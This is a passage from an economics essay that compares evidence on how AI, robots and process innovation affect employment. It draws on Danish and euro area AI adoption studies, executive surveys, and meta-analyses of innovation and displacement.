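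Reduced hiring accounts for the shortfall. The number of workers with less than two years at the firm fell by about a quarter relative to trend, while departures did not rise. Young university graduates accounted for most of the shortfall. Yotzov and colleagues cite a similar pattern in American payroll data, from which Brynjolfsson and co-authors (2025) estimated that generative AI had cut the relative employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations by 16%.

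Among small firms, the fastest-growing adopters grew about as fast as the fastest-growing non-adopters, but adopters grew more slowly at the median and below. Similarly, studies of earlier innovations found that they went with more jobs mainly in fast-growing firms. Perhaps firms with plenty of demand used AI to expand, while others used it to avoid replacing people who left. The Danish figures cannot settle this. They show that the growth in AI use came almost entirely from text and code generation, but not why firms used these tools.

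Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. A firm may adopt AI and slow its hiring as parts of one strategy. Their method also extends a trend from only two years, when many firms were still recovering from the pandemic. If adopters had been growing four percentage points a year faster than they could sustain, and non-adopters had not, a gap of 11% would open in about three years even if AI had no effect. It would also widen steadily, as the Danish gap did. The close match between the two groups before 2023 is weak evidence against this explanation, because the trend was fitted to those same years.

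Other findings count against this explanation. The shortfall was more than three times as large in occupations exposed to AI as in others. A general slowdown after a hiring boom would not obviously produce that difference, unless the boom had been concentrated in the same occupations. In the June version of *Prompting Change*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) estimated a shortfall of about 8% over two years. The estimate rose to about 14% when they gave more weight to non-adopters that had resembled adopters in size, pay and hours. Differences in these characteristics therefore do not seem to have created the gap, though estimates of its size range from 6% to 14% depending on the method.

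The finding on firm size is also less settled than the rest. In the June version, giving large firms more weight produced the same general pattern of decline, which is hard to reconcile with the September finding that large adopters stayed on their path.

About half of the Danish adopters said that AI had not yet been profitable. If it had let them operate with 11% fewer staff, more of them would probably have found it profitable. Managers may have held back on hiring because they expected savings that had not arrived.

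### Why the euro area and Danish results differ

| | ECB analysis | Danish study |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether headcount rose, fell or stayed the same | Employment in full-time equivalents |
| Period | One quarter of 2025 | Every month from 2023 to late 2025 |
| AI firms | All users, by intensity | Firms that first used AI in 2023 |
| Compared with | Non-users with similar recent business results | The firm's own earlier trend, then non-users in its industry |
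| Small firms | More hiring | About 15% below trend |
| Large firms | No difference | No clear difference |

Much of the disagreement between the Danish and ECB results comes from measuring different outcomes over different periods. A shortfall of ten jobs over twelve quarters is less than one a quarter. A furniture maker that hires one person instead of two has fewer workers than it otherwise would have, yet it still reports a rise in headcount. The Danish study also counts every adopter, however little it uses AI. The comparable ECB result, for firms making any use of AI, showed no significant difference, while the 4% figure applies only to the 7% of firms that use AI intensively. A slow shortfall in Denmark is therefore compatible with no visible effect in a quarterly survey.

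Lebastard and Sondermann suggest that firms may hire people to introduce AI while the old way of working continues, in which case job losses would come later. The Danish data give this little support, since the gap opened in 2023 and then widened, with no early rise in employment. Yotzov and colleagues cite other Danish evidence that chatbots had almost no effect on workplace employment up to 2024, but that evidence may end too early to show a gap that was still small.

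Both studies place the effect in small firms but with opposite signs, which makes their results harder to reconcile. Part of the reason may be that they define "small" differently. The ECB survey includes firms with fewer than ten employees, which are the most likely to want AI for new products, while the Danish study's reference population covers only firms with at least ten.

The most serious problem for the positive result is probably the comparison group, firms that don't use AI. By December 2025 these were only about 30% of euro area firms, and as many of them were cutting staff as adding it. Bonin and colleagues argue that by 2025 they were no longer a credible benchmark. The problem is growing, as *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (Danmarks Nationalbank, 2026) reports that 59% of Danish firms now use AI. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) found that size and digital infrastructure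 predicted adoption of AI and related technologies in Denmark, so non-users differ from users in ways that also affect hiring.

The Danish comparison could be wrong in the opposite direction. When a graduate joins a non-adopter instead of an adopter, the gap between the two groups widens by two jobs, but total employment stays the same. The bank found no clear effect on total employment, and one of its governors, Signe Krogstrup, suggested that people who would have joined adopters had found work elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). Employment fell in the industries most exposed to AI, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the fall to adoption. The rest arose because those industries had more firms that were shrinking anyway.

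Studies can avoid having to choose a comparison group by predicting adoption from something outside the firm. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues matched European firms with similar American ones, in a sample of more than 12,000 firms, and used the American firms' adoption rates as an instrument. AI raised output per worker by 4% and had no adverse effect on employment. Like the European robot counts in the American regional study, this instrument deals with much of the reverse causation, but not with a boom or slump that affects the same kind of firm on both continents.

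This result is closer to the ECB analysis than to the Danish one, but it describes the short run, so I would not take it as refuting a shortfall that took almost three years to reach 11%.

### What executives report and expect

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected employment at their own firms over the past three years. More than 90% reported no effect. The average reported effect ranged from −0.14% in the UK to +0.32% in Australia.

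This is hard to reconcile with a Danish gap of 11%. Either much of that gap has causes other than AI, or managers do not count a job as lost to AI if they never advertised it. The second is plausible, since the furniture maker would not keep a record of clerks it did not hire.

The same executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while raising productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%. They therefore expected extra output to make up for a little over half of the labour saved, roughly as in the example of the furniture maker's tables, where five of eight jobs came back.

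| Expected effect of AI on employment over three years | Change |
|---|---|
| UK | −1.4% |
| US | −1.2% |
| Average of the four countries | −0.7% |
| US employees' own expectation for their firms | +0.5% |

German and Australian firms expected smaller effects on employment than British and American ones. Across the four countries, 63% of firms expected no effect. British firms that expected a reduction thought about two thirds of it would come from hiring fewer people, which is also how Danish adopters fell behind.

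Larger British firms expected bigger job cuts, the opposite of the pattern by firm size in Denmark. In the euro area, large firms also more often named reducing personnel costs as a reason for using AI. They may be slower to act on that aim than a firm where one person decides whether to replace a clerk.

These forecasts are beliefs rather than measured effects. Yotzov and colleagues show that their panels predict total employment a year ahead quite accurately, but this does not test whether executives can isolate the part due to AI. Firms chose from five ranges, and the researchers counted any cut above 5% as 7.5%, so a firm that expected to halve its staff would enter the average as a 7.5% cut. Expectations are also changing quickly. British firms predicted a fall of 0.8% in early 2025 and, less than a year later, a fall of 1.4%. The survey does not cover new firms, which may create jobs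 with AI.

The forecasts are another indication that firms' purpose in using AI matters. The British sectors that expected the largest job losses were wholesale and retail, at −2.0%, and hotels and restaurants, at −1.8%. In the euro area, firms in trade named personnel costs as a reason for using AI most often, and those in accommodation and transport did so more often than average. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it compares different countries and covers only a few sectors.

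## Why innovation surveys report less displacement than robot and computer studies

The Danish and euro area studies of AI reach different results partly because they measure different outcomes over different periods. The same problem is larger in older research on technology and jobs, where studies of robots and computers report displacement far more often than studies of innovation do.

Hötte and colleagues counted how often studies found displacement, which they call replacement. They searched a database of academic journals for articles published between 1988 and April 2021 that mentioned technology together with labour or employment in the title, abstract or keywords. From the 8,748 results, they kept 127 studies of how technology affected employment in at least one developed country. They recorded whether each study found displacement and what it found for total employment, though not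 every study covered both.

| Measure of technology | Displacement: found | Displacement: depends | Displacement: weak or none | Total jobs: gain | Total jobs: depends or weak | Total jobs: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Computers and communications | 23 | 3 | 11 | 7 | 17 | 2 |
| Innovation | 3 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Productivity growth | 13 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
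| Other, such as patents or automation risk | 22 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 6 |

The gap in displacement between robot and innovation studies is too large to be explained by chance. If the 16 findings of displacement had been spread at random among those 27 studies, three or fewer would have been in innovation studies only about one time in 500. The evidence for a gap in total employment is much weaker. Three robot studies found a net loss and no innovation study did, but chance would produce that pattern about one time in eight.

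### How the review counts

The review counts a study as supporting displacement if it finds a significant effect. It classifies a study as "depends" if the effect varies with the type of technology or the group of firms or workers, as "weak" if the effect is negligible or barely significant, and as "no support" if the effect is insignificant or has the opposite sign.

These rules almost guarantee a low score for innovation research. Innovation studies usually estimate separate effects for product and process innovation, and a study is classified as "depends" if only one of them displaces labour. Robot studies have no such split, and none was classified as "depends". Counting the "depends" studies as evidence of displacement would raise the innovation score from 3 of 12 to as many as 10 of 12, close to the robot score of 13 of 15. That is a generous reading, since some of those seven studies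 found only weak or imprecise falls in employment, and in one the fall came from product innovation.

How to classify individual studies is also debatable. The study by Dachs and colleagues is counted as finding displacement, but its estimates were close to zero in booms and recessions, so it seems to belong clearly under "depends".

Hötte and colleagues apply more lenient rules to robot and computer studies. They accept a fall in the share of low-skilled workers as support for displacement, even though they say such a shift is not sufficient evidence. They therefore count Graetz and Michaels as finding displacement, although robots did not significantly reduce total employment in that study. Most of the 23 computer studies they count as supporting displacement start from theories about which skills or tasks computers replace, so the same leniency probably inflates that number.

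The innovation group is also an odd sample. One of the twelve studies, by Calvino and Virgillito (2018), is itself a literature review. Others, such as van Reenen's study of major British innovations and Pellegrino and colleagues' study of spending on machinery, do not use innovation surveys. The group leaves out both the four-country study by Harrison and colleagues and the German panel study by Lachenmaier and Rottmann, perhaps because their abstracts did not contain the search terms. Most of the 15 robot studies use the same robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics, so they amount to fewer than 15 independent tests.

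Most importantly, the review counts studies regardless of the size of the effect each one found. Hötte and colleagues conclude that job creation has typically more than offset displacement, partly because 87 findings support job creation, through new work or higher real incomes, compared with 69 that support displacement. But a study that finds ten jobs lost and one created adds one to each side. The count of studies on total employment is better evidence, with 26 reporting a gain and 16 a loss, although 47 reported neither.

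### Averaging the estimates

Ugur, Awaworyi Churchill and Solomon (2018), in *Technological innovation and employment in derived labour demand models*, combined 570 estimates from 35 studies of how innovation affects the demand for labour. They used a meta-regression, which treats published estimates as data and can take account of their size and precision. On average, innovation raised employment slightly, but the estimates varied widely, and the studies' features explained only a small part of the variation. The published results also leaned towards the prevailing hypotheses about product and process innovation, which suggests that researchers or journals were more likely to drop results that did not fit.

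*The effects of product and process innovation on employment* (Arenas Díaz, Guerrero and Heijs, 2024) removes one source of variation, differences in method, by comparing 313 estimates from 27 studies that all used Harrison and colleagues' equation. In that equation, β is the labour needed for new products relative to old ones, and α₁ is the extra change in labour at firms that innovated only in their processes.

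| Average estimate | Number | β | α₁, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 313 | 0.95 | −0.9 |
| Developed countries | 145 | 0.92 | −1.9 |
| Developing countries | 168 | 0.97 | +0.1 |
| Manufacturing | 254 | 0.96 | −1.1 |
| Services | 46 | 0.89 | 0.0 |
| With an instrument | 201 | 1.01 | −0.3 |
| Without an instrument | 112 | 0.83 | −1.9 |

The last two rows swap the labels that Arenas Díaz and colleagues published, which are very probably the wrong way round. In describing their data, they say that 64% of the estimates (about 200 of 313) use an instrument, and their regressions link instruments to a higher β. Harrison and colleagues also got a β close to 1 with an instrument and a lower one without.

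New products needed about as much labour as old ones almost everywhere. The estimates for process innovation ranged from −12.5% to +26%, so findings on displacement differ even among studies that use the same equation. The average estimate is small.

Arenas Díaz and colleagues then corrected for selective publication. If researchers published everything, imprecise estimates would scatter evenly around the true effect. If they mostly published displacement, the imprecise estimates would lean towards it. The test is a regression:

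published estimate = corrected effect + bias × standard error

Published results leaned towards displacement, clearly so in developed countries. Correcting for this gives an α₁ of −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, and widens the gap between innovation and robot studies. That gap could change once someone applies the same test to the robot studies.

The corrected effect of zero is hard to trust, though. Its standard error is 0.04, but combining 313 independent estimates with the average standard error of 2.2 would give a standard error of about 0.12. Some studies may have recorded a 2% change as 0.02, which would make them look a hundred times more precise than the rest and let them dominate the result. The data also contain a negative standard error, which is impossible. The plain average of about 2% displacement in developed countries is a safer guide, although it would be too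 close to zero if some studies did use fractions.

The meta-regression does little to clarify which firms displace most. It links large firms to less displacement and developing countries to more, but the simple averages show the opposite. Both methods find more displacement in manufacturing than in services.

### New processes that save no labour

Innovation surveys record whether a firm introduced a new process, but a new process need not save labour. The German survey that Rammer analysed shows how often new processes don't save labour, because it also records whether they lowered the average cost per unit.

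| Germany | 2002 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers with a process innovation | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| Manufacturers whose process innovation cut costs | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Service firms with a process innovation | 25.7% | 22.2% |
| Service firms whose process innovation cut costs | 11.4% | 8.6% |

In 2002, 69% of manufacturers with a new process had cut their costs. By 2017 the share was 48%, and in services it was 39%. In both years, more firms reported better quality than lower costs. These figures use the old definition of process innovation. The 2018 definition, which includes marketing and administrative changes, has probably lowered the shares further.

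Firms that did not cut their costs probably did not save much labour. If only the 69% that cut costs displaced workers, Harrison and colleagues' estimate of 6.2% for German process-only innovators would mean an average of 9% at those firms and none at the rest. This calculation is rough, because the cost question covers a slightly later period and includes firms with new products, but it fits the average cost saving of 8% to 10% that cost-cutting firms reported.

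Dilution matters more in services. If new processes displaced 8% of labour at the 44% of process innovators that cut costs in 2002, and none at the rest, the average would be about 3.5%. Harrison and colleagues could reliably detect displacement in services only if it was at least about 6% or 7%, so they would probably have missed it.

#### Small firms and large firms

Averages across firms also hide displacement because most firms are small, and small firms rarely cut costs through new processes. Between 2006 and 2017, 9% of German firms with 10 to 19 employees had a cost-cutting process innovation, compared with 60% of firms with 1,000 or more. Across all firms in each group, including those without any innovation, unit costs fell by an average of 1.2% in the smaller firms and 5.7% in the larger ones.

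Harrison and colleagues give every firm the same weight, while exposure studies usually count people. Suppose an industry has 100 joineries of ten people each and one factory with 1,000, and a new technology cuts costs more in the factory than in the joineries. The average cost cut could be about 1.2% across firms, because the factory is only one firm out of 101, but about 3.5% across workers, because half of them are in the factory. If labour savings are proportional to cost savings, they would look nearly three times as large in an exposure study.

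The German figures on cost savings are least reliable for the largest firms, where they matter most. More than a third of the firms with 1,000 or more employees that reported a cost saving did not say how large it was. Across all firms, 71% of the replies were one of five round numbers, such as 5% or 10%.

#### What robot counts include

Robots are concentrated in the industries where process innovation cuts costs the most. Rammer found the largest average cost reductions in electronics, followed by cars and machinery, and car and electronics firms had more than half of the robots in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data. Robot studies therefore cover the more labour-saving process innovations, while innovation surveys average these with changes such as better invoicing and faster delivery.

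Robot counts also include machines that surveys leave out. If the furniture maker buys nine more of a robot arm it already uses, it may truthfully report no innovation, but the robot count rises by nine. Any labour the nine arms save is counted in the efficiency trend. In Harrison and colleagues' German sample, that trend lowered average employment growth by 7.5 percentage points, while displacement at process-only innovators lowered it by 0.6 points.

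Productivity studies count every rise in output per worker or per unit of all inputs, whether or not anyone reports an innovation. Thirteen of the 17 in the review found displacement, and five of 13 found a net loss of jobs, a larger share than for robots. Much of the labour that technology saves seems to come from productivity growth that innovation surveys do not attribute to innovation. But productivity also moves with the business cycle, so not all of its growth comes from technology.

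### Better measures of process innovation

If innovation surveys report less displacement because they only ask a yes-or-no question about new processes, researchers who know what a new process did should find more. Two recent studies partly test this.

Garg, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the prevalence and direction of innovation*, had language models fill in an innovation survey on behalf of about 600,000 companies in 40 countries. The models named nearly six million recent product and process innovations. A further prompt was used to label each innovation as labour-saving if it automated tasks or reduced the need for labour, and as labour-augmenting if it complemented workers or raised their productivity.

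| Share of all companies | Any | Labour-augmenting | Labour-saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product innovation | Over 40% | 24% | About 8% |
| Process innovation | Over 25% | About 15% | About 7% to 8% |

Only about 30% of companies with a process innovation had a labour-saving one. If those companies each displaced 10% of their labour and the others none, the average displacement across process innovators would be 3%. Innovation surveys report effects in this range, so a plausible reason for their weak results is that they average labour-saving process innovations with other kinds.

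The 30% probably understates the share of new processes that displace labour. If a better jig lets an assembler finish twelve tables a day instead of ten, Garg and colleagues would presumably label it labour-augmenting, because it makes the assembler more productive. But it is still displacement, because each table now takes 17% less labour. Companies also have more reason to publicise tools that help their staff than machines that replace them, and the models can draw only on what companies and others have published.

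Garg and colleagues checked the answers against company accounts. Companies with a process innovation score one standard deviation higher had about 2.5% higher productivity, after adjusting for labour, capital, sector and country. This suggests that the answers contain real information, although a model might report more innovations for successful companies because more people write about them. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours companies with a large online presence. They did not measure the innovations' effect on jobs, so the survey can show how many new processes are meant to save labour but not how much labour they save.

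The other attempt, Wadho and Chaudhry's *Measuring process innovation outputs and understanding their implications for firms and workers* (2024), did measure employment. It collected data on five results of new processes at Pakistani firms: lower costs, fewer defects, shorter production cycles, more capacity and better product quality. All five were associated with higher sales and labour productivity. New processes did not lead to fewer jobs, and there were some signs that firms employed more skilled workers.

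The precise question revealed no displacement, but the firms may well have displaced labour and regained it through higher sales, as the German process innovators did. Higher output per worker means less labour for a given output, unless the rise came only from higher prices for better goods. Knowing that a process cut costs does not separate the jobs it displaced from those regained through higher sales, so this result does not rule out that a vague question hides displacement.

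The result also agrees with earlier research that used cruder measures. *Employment effect of innovation*, which covers Bangladesh and Pakistan, found that product and process innovation both raised employment, in low-technology and high-technology industries. Better measurement did not change the conclusion in Pakistan, but it might in countries with more automation.

### Product and process innovation in the same firm

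The coefficient α₁ leaves out firms with both a new process and a new product. Arenas Díaz and colleagues consider this a serious limitation, because many new products need new processes.

A simple upper estimate of the displacement this could hide assumes that firms with both product and process innovations, 27.4% of German manufacturers, saved as much labour on their old products as process-only innovators did, 6.2%. These firms' old products still brought in about 83% of their starting sales. The hidden displacement would then be 27.4% × 6.2% × 0.83, or about 1.4 percentage points of average employment growth, which would raise total displacement from 0.6 points to 2.

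The data show little sign of displacement on that scale. If product innovators had saved a lot of extra labour on their old products, their labour per unit of sales should have fallen faster than at firms that did not innovate. In Germany it fell by 7.3% in both groups. The difference was 0.7 percentage points in Spain, 1.3 in France and 2.3 in the UK. Larger savings are possible only if new products needed more labour than old ones, which would have offset the savings. Hall and colleagues' test for Italy gave a similar result. The overlap probably explains a small part of the gap, perhaps more in the UK than elsewhere.

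### Prices, and how the distortions add up

Missing price data lowers the estimate of displacement further, because displacement looks smaller at firms that pass on their savings through lower prices. Most robot studies avoid this problem in their employment estimates because they count jobs or hours directly.

The combined effect can be large. Suppose 100 furniture makers report a new process and no new product. In 45 of them the process cuts labour and all other inputs by 10% per table, and in the other 55 it saves nothing, so the average displacement is 4.5%. If the 45 firms pass on 40% of their savings while the industry price index stays the same, estimated displacement drops to 2.7%. At a pass-through of 9%, the figure implied by García and colleagues' Spanish data, it would be 4.1%.

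These firms are invented, but the shares are close to the real ones, and the result is not far from the 1.9% average in developed countries. The Dutch firms that bought robots needed roughly 10% less labour per unit of output. An innovation survey could therefore report displacement of 2% or 3% in an economy where automating firms displace 10%, and both figures would be correct. I think this explains more of the disagreement about displacement than anything else.

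### Jobs taken from rivals

The gap in total employment, however, comes mainly from business stealing, in which innovating firms take sales from competitors. Studies of firms count the jobs gained this way, while studies of whole industries or regions also count the jobs competitors lose.

Nine of the twelve innovation studies in the displacement count compare firms, two compare industries and one is the literature review. Robot studies mostly compare industries, regions or countries. If this difference explains the disagreement, robot studies that follow firms should report employment effects as favourable as those in innovation studies, and innovation studies of industries or regions should report less favourable ones.

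Firm-level studies of robots look favourable because adopters in Spain, the Netherlands and France grew while their competitors shrank. Similarly, Hötte and colleagues list studies of American banks and of small and medium-sized firms in the EU and Turkey, none of which found that computers reduced the number of jobs.

Innovation studies of whole industries and regions are scarcer, but most of them report displacement from process innovation. Greenan and Guellec found that process innovation created jobs at French firms but was associated with higher job destruction in French industries. According to Hötte and colleagues, Cirillo (2017) found that process innovation mostly saved labour in European industries, especially among clerks, craft workers and manual workers. Capello and Lenzi (2013) found that it reduced the demand for labour in European regions at all skill levels.

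One study in the review, Fung (2006), instead found that patented process innovations at American banks between 1992 and 2002 were associated with higher demand for labour at banks that had not innovated. An innovation can take customers from competitors, but the ideas behind it can also spread to them.

Business stealing is probably the largest reason why firm studies report net job gains from new processes. Its size is unknown because nobody has followed the same process innovations at both firm and industry level with good data on competitors. Harrison and colleagues calculated their one-third limit for product innovators, so it does not limit how many jobs process innovators take from competitors. Business stealing does not explain the low estimates of α₁, which already hold the output of old products constant.

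### Firms that close and firms that open

Innovation surveys usually leave out firms that closed, so they would report too few job losses if automation drove many competitors out of business.

The only evidence on closures in the review by Hötte and colleagues suggests that they are not the main problem. Fort and co-authors (2018) found that employment fell in some American manufacturing industries as productivity rose, and that the fall came through new plants, which used less labour from the start, rather than through the closure of existing ones.

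Surveys also miss displacement that occurs through new plants. A joinery that opens with an automatic cutting line never had sawyers to replace, so an industry can lose sawyers without any firm reporting displacement. This may explain part of the gap, but one descriptive study of one country is not enough to show how much, and other countries might have more closures.

### The two-year window

Most innovation surveys measure employment over about two years, while Acemoglu and Restrepo's main estimate covers 17 years. If job losses arrive slowly, short studies would miss them.

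Evidence on whether job losses take time to appear is mixed. Feldmann's (2013) study of industrial countries, as summarised by Hötte and colleagues, found that higher patenting reduced employment in the short term, but the effect then faded. Gaggl and Wright (2017) found that computers at first raised demand for non-routine office and professional work, but this gain also shrank over time. Job losses from robots in the United States were smaller over the longer period to 2014. Only the Danish AI result, in which the shortfall kept growing for almost three years, clearly fits the idea that losses build slowly.

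A short window makes displacement look small because it covers few innovations. Displacement at German process-only innovators took about 0.6 percentage points off average employment growth in two years. If that rate continued for 14 years, the length of adoption that robot studies cover, the total would be about 4 points before counting any compensation. Comparing a two-year effect with a 14-year one therefore overstates the gap.

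So the window explains some of the difference in size, but it gives no reason to expect that the sign would change.

### Growing firms innovate

Firms that are already growing are more likely to innovate, so a simple comparison of innovating and non-innovating firms can make it look as if innovation created jobs that came from strong demand.

Ugur and colleagues found evidence that, across studies, ordinary regressions overstated the effect of innovation on jobs, while methods that correct for lasting differences between firms by comparing changes within the same firm understated it. The true average gain is probably between the two estimates.

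The bias can be large. In the euro area survey of AI users, the hiring gap fell from 21 points to about 4 after adjustment, and adjusting for firms' recent business results probably explains most of that drop. Robot studies that follow firms have the same weakness. The regional studies largely avoid it because of how they calculate exposure.

Fast sales growth may also make innovation surveys overstate displacement. When a firm's sales jump, it often serves the extra customers with its existing staff for a while, so its labour per unit of sales falls even if its new machine saved no working time. Sales grew faster at process-only innovators than at non-innovators in France, Germany and the UK, so some of the measured displacement there may only reflect existing staff being busier. Correcting for growth would then lower both the job gains and the displacement estimated from innovation surveys.
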